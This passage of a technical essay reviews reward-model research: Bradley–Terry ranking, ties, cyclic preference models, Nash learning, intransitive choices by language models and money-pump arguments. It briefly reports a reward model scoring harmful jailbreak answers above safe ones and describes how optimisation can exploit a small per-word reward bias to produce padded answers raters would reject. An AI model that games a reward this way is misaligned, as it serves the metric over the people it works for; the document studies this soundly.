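*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average rate at which an answer beats the others. In the example, A averages 60%, and B and C both average 45%, so B and C get equal scores.

The proof starts from the condition used to check the scores. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss, and for each answer this happens when

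sum of its predicted win rates = sum of its observed win rates

If A has a higher average win rate than B, the fit must give A a higher score. If A's score were no higher, its predicted chance of beating any third answer would be no better than B's, and its predicted chance of beating B would be at most 50%, so its predicted total couldn't exceed B's. But the predicted totals have to equal the observed ones, and A's observed total is higher.

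The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any answer. Real training satisfies none of these assumptions exactly, and the table of missing pairs shows how much uniform sampling matters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. This includes who the rater is, which standard she has in mind and random lapses of attention. It covers both the rater who switches from accuracy to tone and the three raters who each stick to one standard, and training treats the two cases alike.

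### What an average leaves out

The Borda count can rank an answer above one that most raters prefer to it, even when there is no cycle. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer A has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. B has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the others, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A also has the highest average value, 6 compared with 2.8 for B. Yet B's average win rate is 65% and A's is 60%, so the reward model ranks B first.

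The comparisons with C determine the outcome, even though raters like C least. If they had compared only A and B, A would have come first. An answer's score therefore depends partly on which other answers were in the comparisons.

The strength of people's preferences is also lost. Suppose half of a group gains 3 units from choosing B instead of A, and the other half loses 1. In another group, half gains 1 and the other half loses 3. B is better on average for the first group and worse for the second, but both groups split evenly between A and B, so no method that uses only their choices can distinguish them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that identifying different types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

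To measure a practical consequence, Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's preference data, with half the comparisons labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model's input didn't include which criterion applied, and GPT-3.5 relabelled half of the data so that the prompts wouldn't reveal it. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness.

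Their remedy is a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. An answer that is very helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution. Judging every answer by the bottom of its distribution cut the failure rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* (2026) develops a similar idea with a fixed set of ratings and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. A distribution can reveal that raters disagree, but if the policy is then trained on a single summary of it, such as the mean or the low end, that summary again puts the answers in a single order.

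### Three ways to record a tie

Ties need a model of their own before anyone can say what happens when the data leave them out. Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967 by adding a tie parameter, θ, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θe^r(B))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A beats B) − P(B beats A)

If θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary one. At θ = 5, two equally good answers tie two-thirds of the time. θ acts like a blurred version of Luce's threshold, since A beats B half the time when A's lead is ln θ, or about 1.6 points for θ = 5.

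A developer who has tied judgements but wants to use the ordinary formula can drop them, count each as half a win for both answers, or send the pair back and make the rater choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out the effect of the last option, assuming that raters choose at random when they have to break a tie. The learned lead is then

learned lead = true lead + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−true lead)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−true lead))]

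The added term always has the opposite sign to the true lead, so forced choices make answers look more alike than they are. Counting half a win for each answer gives the same result on average, with less noise. Dropping ties has the opposite effect, because it removes the evidence that the answers were close. For θ = 5, the formulas give:

| True lead | Win / tie / loss | Learned lead, ties dropped | Learned lead, ties split or forced |
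|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% / 67% / 17% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 35% / 58% / 7% | 1.64 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 60% / 38% / 3% | 3.12 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 92% / 8% / 0.4% | 5.53 | 3.08 |

The order of two answers stays the same either way, but the distances between answers change and no longer add up. If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, the gaps estimated from forced choices are 1.30 each, or 2.60 in total, while the gap estimated from comparing A with C directly is 3.08. No set of scores matches all three gaps, so a scalar model has to compromise even though the raters' underlying scores were consistent.

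### How an indifference becomes a ranking

The rater from earlier who noticed only differences above 1.5 was indifferent between answers of quality 0 and 1, and between 1 and 2, but always preferred 2 to 0. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, their average win rates are 25%, 50% and 75%. The Bradley–Terry fit gives them scores of −0.76, 0 and 0.76. It predicts that the best answer beats the middle one 68% of the time, although she cannot tell them apart.

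The model ranks the answers correctly, using comparisons with a third answer to separate two that the rater couldn't tell apart side by side. But the gaps between the scores may not match the gaps in quality. A middle answer of quality 0.6 or 1.4 would produce the same ties and get the same score of 0, exactly halfway between its neighbours' scores.

Dropping her ties would be worse. Only the comparison between the best and worst answers would remain, so the middle answer would have no data. The best answer would win every time, and widening the gap between their scores would always improve the fit slightly, so no finite gap would fit best. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* examines data like these, for which the fitted probabilities reach 0 or 1.

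A single forced choice creates the same problem. If a rater flips a coin between two answers and nobody compares either of them again, the recorded winner has won 100% of the time. A reward model can avoid giving that answer an enormous lead because it scores features of the text, and coin flips on similar pairs partly cancel out. They cancel poorly for unusual answers, which have few similar pairs.

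### Training with ties

A reward model can avoid some of these distortions by learning from ties directly. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds Rao and Kupper's formula and an alternative by Davidson to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The loss for a tied pair is then lowest when the two implied rewards are equal. The ordinary loss for a forced choice keeps falling as the gap widens in favour of the chosen response, even if the rater chose at random.

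In a simulation with known rewards, Liu, Ge and Zhu found that their model with ties measured the gaps between answers more accurately, and its advantage grew with θ. They then corrected for the lack of ties in Anthropic's preference data. For a very small language model, accuracy on new pairs rose from 53% to 60% with θ = 5. For a larger one, AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers in 54% to 56% of the comparisons where they picked a winner.

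In their third test, Liu, Ge and Zhu used two AI models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, instead of humans to label ties in the Anthropic data. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553. The advantage of training with ties over ordinary training grew as the share of tied pairs rose, and was clear when every pair was a tie. Ordinary training is easy to beat in that last case, because it learns only from choices that the AI labeller considered arbitrary.

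The labels also suggest that θ = 5 is more a useful setting than an estimate of how often people judge two answers equal. At that value, equally good answers would tie two-thirds of the time, but the two models labeled only about 0.5% and 2% of all pairs as ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu say their main limitation is the lack of human data.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) applied the formula to human judgements of generated video, also with a tie parameter of 5. It reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gives tied videos quite different scores, whereas the tie-aware model clusters the score differences near zero. This supports the method more directly, though raters may tie videos for different reasons than they tie written answers.

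Another remedy is to ask raters how much better one answer is than another. The Bradley–Terry formula infers this from how often raters choose each answer, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that frequency is a poor guide. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay for the better answer, across more than 25,000 pairs. One answer was worth 13 cents more than its alternative, and another $6.34 more. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, although the test favoured it because the other model had never been trained on amounts of money. This method also requires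 more precise judgments, even from raters who can barely say which answer is better.

### Answers that nobody can tell apart

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that reward models track people's preferences poorly when two answers are paraphrases of each other. For 150 pairs of answers, they asked three people to estimate how many out of ten users would prefer each answer, and compared these estimates with a popular reward model's predictions.

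The results don't support the claim about paraphrases. The correlation was 0.63 for paraphrases, of which there were only 26 pairs, and 0.64 for answers that were easy to tell apart. The average error was smaller for paraphrases. The model did much worse on questions with several good answers, where the correlation was 0.57, than on questions with one correct answer, where it was 0.80.

Their proposed fix adds a margin, m, to the loss:

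loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley–Terry formula. Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times and set m to 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.4 for a 7–3 split and 0 for a 5–5 split. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 on paraphrases. The small gain on paraphrases makes sense because a margin of 0 restores the ordinary loss. The method pushes the scores of unanimous pairs further apart but, unlike a tie-aware loss, doesn't pull the scores of tied pairs together.

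Liu, Ge and Zhu cite an experiment that gives better evidence about near-ties. Another team trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data. In one example, a user wants help with a running routine. In the chosen reply, the assistant asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and in the rejected one it asks what kind of program the user is looking for. On average, the ten models scored the chosen reply 0.0027 points higher, with a standard deviation of 0.22. For this pair, then, which reply a model scores higher, and by how much, depends mostly on chance variation in training.

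### What optimisation does with a small difference

A rater can ignore a difference of 0.22 points, but the algorithm that trains the policy cannot. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the ideal solution has a simple form:

chance of an answer ∝ chance under the starting model × e^(score / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Ge and Zhu use 0.1 in their own training, which multiplies every score difference by ten before taking the exponential. For two answers that the starting model would write equally often, this gives:

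| Source of the score difference | Lead | How much more often the policy writes the leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical replies about running, one standard deviation apart | 0.22 | 9 times |
| Answer A over B or C in the fitted cycle | 0.405 | 58 times |
| Best answer over the middle one, which the rater could not tell apart | 0.76 | About 1,900 times |

If the policy could write only the three answers in the cycle, it would write A 97% of the time, even though raters choose C over A 60% of the time. A stronger penalty would make the policy favor A less, and real training usually doesn't reach the ideal solution.

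For a single pair of near-identical answers, the effect hardly matters, because no user would notice which one the policy wrote. A small bias becomes dangerous when it always favours the same kind of answer. Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.001 points for each word. A rater comparing two answers that differed by one word could never detect this, but an answer with 500 extra words would score 0.5 points higher and be almost 150 times as likely. Optimisation can therefore move the policy through the series of padded answers about the rug, one word at a time, to an answer that raters would reject if they compared it with the first.

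### Is it a mistake to impose precision?

In *The precision fallacy* (2026), the philosopher Johanna Thoma criticises a similar step in economics. Some economists correct people's inconsistent preferences before using them to measure welfare. But people often have vague desires. Someone who wants a tasteful flat, for example, may be indifferent between each flat and the next in a series that runs from tacky to tasteful in tiny steps, yet prefer the last flat to the first. Economists who "purify" her preferences replace this intransitive pattern with a transitive ranking and treat the ranking as a measure of what is good for her by her own standards.

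Thoma grants that rationality may require the person to have a precise ranking, for example because an agent without one could be open to a money pump. But neither this requirement nor her desires determine which ranking she should adopt. She could draw the line between tacky and tasteful at any of several flats. Until she does, no precise ranking is hers, so asking her more questions won't reveal one, and an economist who reports one is claiming more than the evidence could show.

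Thoma also worries that economists tend to draw the line using their own values instead, for instance by assuming that people really prefer the healthier snack. If economists then nudge people towards that snack, they may be correcting a choice that was not a mistake.

The argument applies to reward models if someone treats the scores as a measure of what raters want. "More helpful" is vague, like "tasteful", but a scalar model always returns a precise ranking. That ranking may not reflect anyone's values, since it can depend on which answers the raters compared or on a random feature of the training run.

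The best reply, which Thoma herself allows, is that economists can use a precise measure if they openly give up the claim that it reflects only people's own preferences, and defend their way of filling the gaps on other grounds. Developers can defend a reward model in the same way. A chatbot has to give some answer, and if raters are indifferent between two answers, choosing either one overrides nobody's preference. On this view, the scores are only a tool for training, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick suggest.

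This reply is convincing for an isolated tie but weaker for a long series, because raters who are indifferent at every step can still object strongly to the final answer. Thoma adds that the choice of how to fill the gaps should be transparent and under democratic control, but a developer who never recorded the ties could not identify the gaps. She also describes an alternative from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which ranks two options only when people choose consistently between them across contexts. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent would be to ignore score differences below some threshold during training. That would stop the policy from optimizing for differences between neighbouring answers that no rater could see, but the developer would still have to choose the threshold.

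## Which trained systems can hold cyclic preferences?

A scalar reward model turns every cycle into a ranking, but some other trained systems can hold cyclic preferences. AI judges that compare two answers side by side sometimes choose in cycles, although nobody designed them to. Some researchers have deliberately built preference models that can represent cycles. A chatbot asked to pick between options can also choose in a cycle, whatever kind of reward model its developers used.

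### Two numbers instead of one

An ordinary pairwise model has to process answers two at a time, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 answers, and its result can depend on which answer comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the General Preference Model, which avoids both problems by processing each answer once and giving it a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score.

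In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, so each answer is an arrow pointing out from the centre of a circle. If A has the numbers (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the score for A over B is

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the answers reverses the score's sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of presentation can't affect which one wins. For arrows of length 1, the score equals the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B, so each answer beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it.

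Three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle. If A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.866) and C is (−0.5, −0.866), then

s(A over B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(B over C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(C over A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

The model converts a score into a probability with the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula, so a score of 0.866 means each answer beats the next 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues divide scores by 0.1 during training, which raises that probability from 70% to nearly 100%.

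The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second number is 1 for every answer. The score for A over B is then a₁ − b₁, the difference between two ordinary rewards. The tips of the arrows all lie on a straight line to one side of the centre, so the arrows can't go all the way round the circle and no cycle is possible.

A longer vector works like several circles, and the model adds up their scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers per answer, this sum can reproduce any pattern of pairwise scores.

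### Where the test cycles came from

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cyclic preferences. They took answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and looked for sets of three that form a cycle when the criterion changes from one comparison to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on another criterion. The General Preference Model predicted the preferences in all four resulting datasets with 100% accuracy, while a Bradley–Terry model scored between 50% and 63%.

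Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry results with random guessing, but a ranking can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so a score of 63% is close to the maximum of 67%. The perfect score shows that the model can hold a cyclic preference it was trained on, but it is less impressive than it looks because the models were trained for 50 passes over a few hundred examples and tested on pairs from the same dataset.

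The cycles do not come from raters who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. They come from the rule for building the dataset, which changes the standard from pair to pair, like the rater who judged one pair by accuracy and the next by tone. Zhang and colleagues also give examples meant to show that cycles can occur without a change of criteria. In one, three answers describe an arts centre in Mississippi:

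| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

They attribute the preference for A over B to accuracy, and the preference for B over C to B's discussing the right institution. The standard seems to change here too. C scores higher than B on three of the four criteria, and C has the highest total, followed by A and then B.

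The model also did better than a Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. With the small language model Gemma 2B as the base, it scored 82.3% against 74.9%. But RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, so a model can do well on it without representing any cycles. Most of the lead disappeared when another team repeated the comparison.

### Splitting a preference into a ranking and a cycle

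That team, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained both models themselves and found 81.0% for the General Preference Model and 79.8% for Bradley–Terry. They propose a model that keeps an ordinary reward and adds a cyclic part:

score for A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

Any set of pairwise scores can be split in this way. An answer's reward is its average score against all the answers, including a score of 0 against itself, and the cyclic part is whatever the rewards leave unexplained. The cycle from the earlier Bradley–Terry example splits as follows:

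| Choice | Raters | Score (log-odds) | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 70% | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |

A Bradley–Terry model has nowhere to put the last column. (It also tied B with C, while this split puts C slightly ahead, because it averages log-odds instead of win rates.)

Huang and colleagues added an explicit reward because the General Preference Model cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. This is impossible when answers are placed on a single circle, because the best answer would need all the others within half a turn of it in the same direction, and a cycle has to go all the way round. Longer vectors make it possible for some cycles, but they prove that no fixed length is enough for all of them. With a separate reward, the best answer can be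 given a high enough score to beat every member of the cycle.

They tested this on UltraFeedback, using sets of four answers in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Their model found the best answer sooner than the General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. These cycles, too, came from switching between rating criteria.

On RewardBench 2, a harder test, the gains were small. With Gemma 2B the split model scored 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best version of the General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B it scored 71.0%, and the other two both scored 70.1%. Huang and colleagues highlight its lead on questions with several equally correct answers, but with Llama that lead was only 0.98 points. Scores on those questions move in steps of that size, which suggests that there are about 102 questions and that the split model got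 one more right. Removing one of the model's supposedly essential components sometimes raised its overall score by more than half a point, so differences of this size may be noise.

In practice, the ranking and the cyclic part are not cleanly separated. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking. Its size therefore does not measure how cyclic the raters' preferences are.

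### What a policy learns from a cycle

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no answer is best, so "write the best answer" is no longer a usable goal for the policy. Nash learning, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, treats training as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the preference model decides which is better. The goal is the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

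maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Because both players have the same options, some policy guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against any opponent. It may have to mix its answers at random, and theorists call such a mixture a von Neumann winner. When one answer beats every other more than half the time, the policy can give that answer every time.

When three answers form a cycle and each beats the next equally often, the solution is to write each one a third of the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, then a rival that always writes A against this policy meets A, B and C equally often and wins (50% + 70% + 30%) / 3 = 50% of the time. A rival that always writes B or always writes C also wins 50% of the time. A policy that always wrote A would lose 70% of the time to a rival that wrote C.

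For the uneven cycle in the table above, Nash learning's solution is a policy that writes A a third of the time, B a sixth and C half. It therefore avoids the near-total preference for A that the Bradley–Terry scores produced. This mixture hedges against the cycle in the preference model but is not itself a cyclic preference, because the policy writes C more often than A and A more often than B.

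Real training only approximates this. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from every round of their method approaches a von Neumann winner, but in their experiments they trained for three rounds and tested each round's policy separately. After the third round of their own method, with the smaller preference models, the policy trained on the General Preference Model won 48.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, against 44.2% for the one trained on Bradley–Terry rewards. But its answers were 20% longer, and it scored lower on a measure that corrects for length, 37.7% to 42.2%.

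Huang and colleagues start training with more weight on the ranking and gradually shift towards the cyclic part. Their preferred schedule gives the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the ranked part never falls below 1.58. With Llama as the preference model, this schedule gave a length-corrected win rate of 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for equal weights and 38.7% for the reverse schedule. The policy did best when training gave the cyclic part less weight, as one would expect if most of the useful information is in the ranking.

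### Why a transitive reward can produce a cyclic chooser

Suppose a user asks a chatbot trained with a scalar reward model to choose between A and B, then between B and C, then between C and A. These are three different prompts, and scalar scores only have to put the responses to the same prompt in order. The reward model can therefore score "A" highest for the first prompt, "B" for the second and "C" for the third without contradiction. A policy that maximised this reward perfectly would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle.

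A policy would choose transitively if it learned to value each option separately and compare the values. Whether policies learn to do this is an empirical question.

### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied seven models whose weights are public, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair among 50 items, 1,225 pairs in all, on four tasks:

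- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment
- which of two US cities has the larger population
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

The model had to pick one option. The researchers repeated each comparison with four wordings of the instructions and in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

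Chawla and colleagues then tested for strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the items in each triple by average win rate, measured how far the rate for A over C fell below the minimum that the other two rates require, and averaged this shortfall over all triples. To find out how large a shortfall chance alone would produce, they fitted a curve that predicts each pair's result from the gap between the two items' average win rates, then used it to simulate 1,000 datasets with a single underlying order.

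The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every case. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices form a cycle, but strong stochastic transitivity can fail without one, so the test doesn't show how common cycles are.

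Mixing several wordings or orders could create the pattern artificially, just as pooling raters with different standards could. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained in all of them, and its typical size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

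The controls for the letter labels are weaker. The published procedure draws the letters once for each pair of items and keeps them the same for every repetition. If a model is biased towards the letter A, it will favour whichever item has that letter in that pair, and repetition won't average out the bias. Chawla and colleagues concentrated on wording and order, but say that researchers could repeat the test with fixed labels.

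They conclude that no single ordering with noise can explain the choices. That conclusion holds only if the noise affects every item in the same way. A model whose uncertainty varies from item to item might choose in cycles for the same reason as the rater in Rubinstein and Segal's example, whose impressions fluctuated more for some answers than for others.

### One ordering or several?

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model has several orderings and draws one at random for each choice. If it draws ordering k, the chance that it picks A over B is

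P(A over B) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × 1 / (1 + e^−(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B)))

Here αₖ is the probability that the model chooses between the two options at random, with equal odds, instead of using the ordering. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ordering's scores. Every ordering is transitive, but the mixture can produce cyclic preferences, just as a vote among three raters can even when each rater's preferences are consistent.

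The researchers allowed up to five orderings and calculated the effective number of orderings, which gives less weight to those rarely used. In the Moral Machine's human data, for example, three orderings account for 59%, 26% and 15% of choices, so the effective number is 2.57.

| Chooser | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |
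| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The most common human ordering favors sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second is roughly the opposite, and the third resembles neither. The human data pool the votes of many people, so these orderings may belong to different people. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

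Values near five are unreliable, because in simulations the method recovered up to four orderings well but had trouble with five. A model with a value of 1.00 can still be inconsistent. For half-lives, OLMo 3 has a single ordering but one of the largest excess shortfalls in the study, 7.7 points, which the mixture doesn't explain.

The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts comparisons it wasn't fitted to. Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. In most cases it did at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. A preference for certain letters can't explain these gains, since the letters in one pair don't help predict the choice in another. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from noise that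 is correlated between items. They claim only that the model behaves as if it had several orderings, not that these exist inside it.

### Larger models and simpler choices

These results are compatible with *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. According to Chawla and colleagues, that study fitted a single average value with noise to each option. Such values can fit better as models grow, even if a stricter test still detects departures from them.

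The newer data partly support an effect of scale. Gemma 4 31B had a smaller excess shortfall than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. Qwen 3.6 35B did better than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and cities, but its excess on the Moral Machine was more than twice as large (8.6 points versus 3.9). The larger models are also newer, so size may not be the reason for any of these differences. All seven models are small compared with the leading commercial ones.

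A study of investment choices found much more consistency. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to choose between portfolios by replying with a single letter. The models compared options such as an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Their choices scored at or near the maximum for transitivity.

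Whether a model's preferences form cycles probably depends partly on the kind of option. Two numbers describe a portfolio completely, so a model can give each portfolio a single score, such as the return minus a penalty for risk, and preferences based on such scores can't form a cycle. There is no obvious way to score jokes like this. Tversky's gambles also had two attributes and still produced cycles, but a language model that reads "10%" and "11%" can tell neighbouring options apart more easily than his students could.

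The models were less consistent about the strength of their preferences. Buchanan and Foster found that how much a model favoured a portfolio could change when the portfolio moved to a different place in the menu or when a clearly worse third portfolio was added. These shifts rarely changed which portfolio the model preferred unless two were nearly equal. In those close cases, a preference for one menu position could produce a cycle, as it can for AI judges.

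Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to follow a chosen formula for weighing risk against return, and its choices closely matched the formula. Training can therefore give a model a transitive preference when developers can write it down, whereas RLHF is for preferences they can't write down.

### Did vague ratings cause the inconsistency?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several orderings because it learned from millions of writers and from raters with different values. They did not test this. They used the released versions of all seven models, so they can't separate the effects of preference training from those of earlier training on text. They also didn't vary how precise the raters' instructions were.

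The factual tasks count against vagueness as the main explanation. "Has the larger population" is neither vague nor underspecified, and the true answers form a ranking, yet four of the seven models needed more than two orderings for cities. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. This inconsistency seems to come from errors about Denver rather than from ambiguity in the word "larger".

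Missing knowledge and conflicting values fit the results better than a vague standard does. "Funnier" is far vaguer than "longer", so if vagueness were the main cause, the models should have been less consistent about jokes than about half-lives. In five of the six models with figures for both tasks, the excess shortfall was larger for half-lives. For six of the seven models, it was largest on the Moral Machine.

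Vague ratings may still contribute to cyclic preferences. To measure their effect, researchers could collect two sets of ratings for the same answers, one based on "more helpful" and one based on a precise standard, train a copy of the same model on each set, and compare the two models' choices among new options.

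## Can an agent with intransitive preferences be traded into a sure loss?

Some language models choose in cycles on some kinds of question. Whether anyone could profit from this depends on whether the choices come from strict cycles of preference, intransitive indifference or preferential gaps, because each leaves an agent open to different trades.

### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published money pump, from 1955. A dean has three contracts on his desk:

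| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate chooses by rank when the salaries are $500 apart and by salary when they are $1,000 apart, much like the rater who went by clarity only when the gap was large. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with contract A, she pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with contract A again and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

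The pump works only if the payment is small enough that the candidate still wants each swap. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that such a payment may not exist. Gustafsson answers that anyone who really prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin. If even the smallest coin is worth more than that margin, the dean can offer the candidate a lottery in which she has only a small chance of losing the coin. The objection already covers lotteries, since they need a physical device and no device can produce arbitrarily small probabilities. This limit is real, but it protects only an agent whose preferences are too weak to outweigh the smallest payment or risk anyone can offer.

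### An agent that foresees the trades

So far the candidate has judged each swap as if it were the last. Suppose instead that she knows all the dean's offers in advance, and that he charges $20 only for the final swap. She can reason backwards that once she held B, she would pay $20 to return to A, so taking B means ending up with A and $20 less. She prefers C to that, so she swaps A for C, refuses B and pays nothing.

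Dougherty describes this as a common response to money pumps in *A Deluxe Money Pump* and offers a modified pump to get around it. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz had already challenged the response in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). In a pump of this kind, the dean repeats any offer the candidate refuses, up to three offers in all. If she refuses B, he offers it again, and this time she takes it because no further offer will follow. Refusing B the first time would therefore leave her with B, and she prefers A less $20 to that. She reasons the same way about the first offer, so she accepts all three swaps and pays.

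This pump has a weak point. The candidate has to predict how she would choose after a refusal that, by her own lights, would be a mistake. Someone who has just made one mistake may doubt that she will choose well next time. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, set out to remove this weakness. The version in *Money-Pump Arguments* puts the payment first. The candidate holds A, and accepting any offer ends the dealings:

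1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A for free. But at the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. Expecting this, she would take B at the second, because she prefers it to C. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B, and she would rather have A less $20, so she pays. Each choice she predicts making would end the dealings, so her reasoning never relies on her choosing rationally after a mistake. If a small payment never changes her preferences, a dealer can add more rounds until she pays more than $1,000,000 for something she could have kept for free.

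She could still avoid the loss by resolving to say no three times and keeping to that plan. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately. Gustafsson relies on a similar principle, which he calls decision-tree separability: what it is rational to do now depends only on the options still available to the agent. On these views, her earlier plan gives the candidate no reason to refuse when the dean offers C, which she prefers to A.

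She might also say that she minds paying for something she could have kept, so "A less $20, when A was free" is worse for her than plain "A less $20". Gustafsson replies that if we could distinguish outcomes this way without restriction, no series of choices would count as irrational, because we could always redescribe the outcomes to make the choices consistent.

He aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that anyone is likely to run the scheme. A developer is more concerned with whether the agent would actually lose money, and an agent that follows plans would not, whether or not it is rational. But an agent whose preferences form a strict cycle can follow a plan of refusing every offer only by choosing against those preferences at some step.

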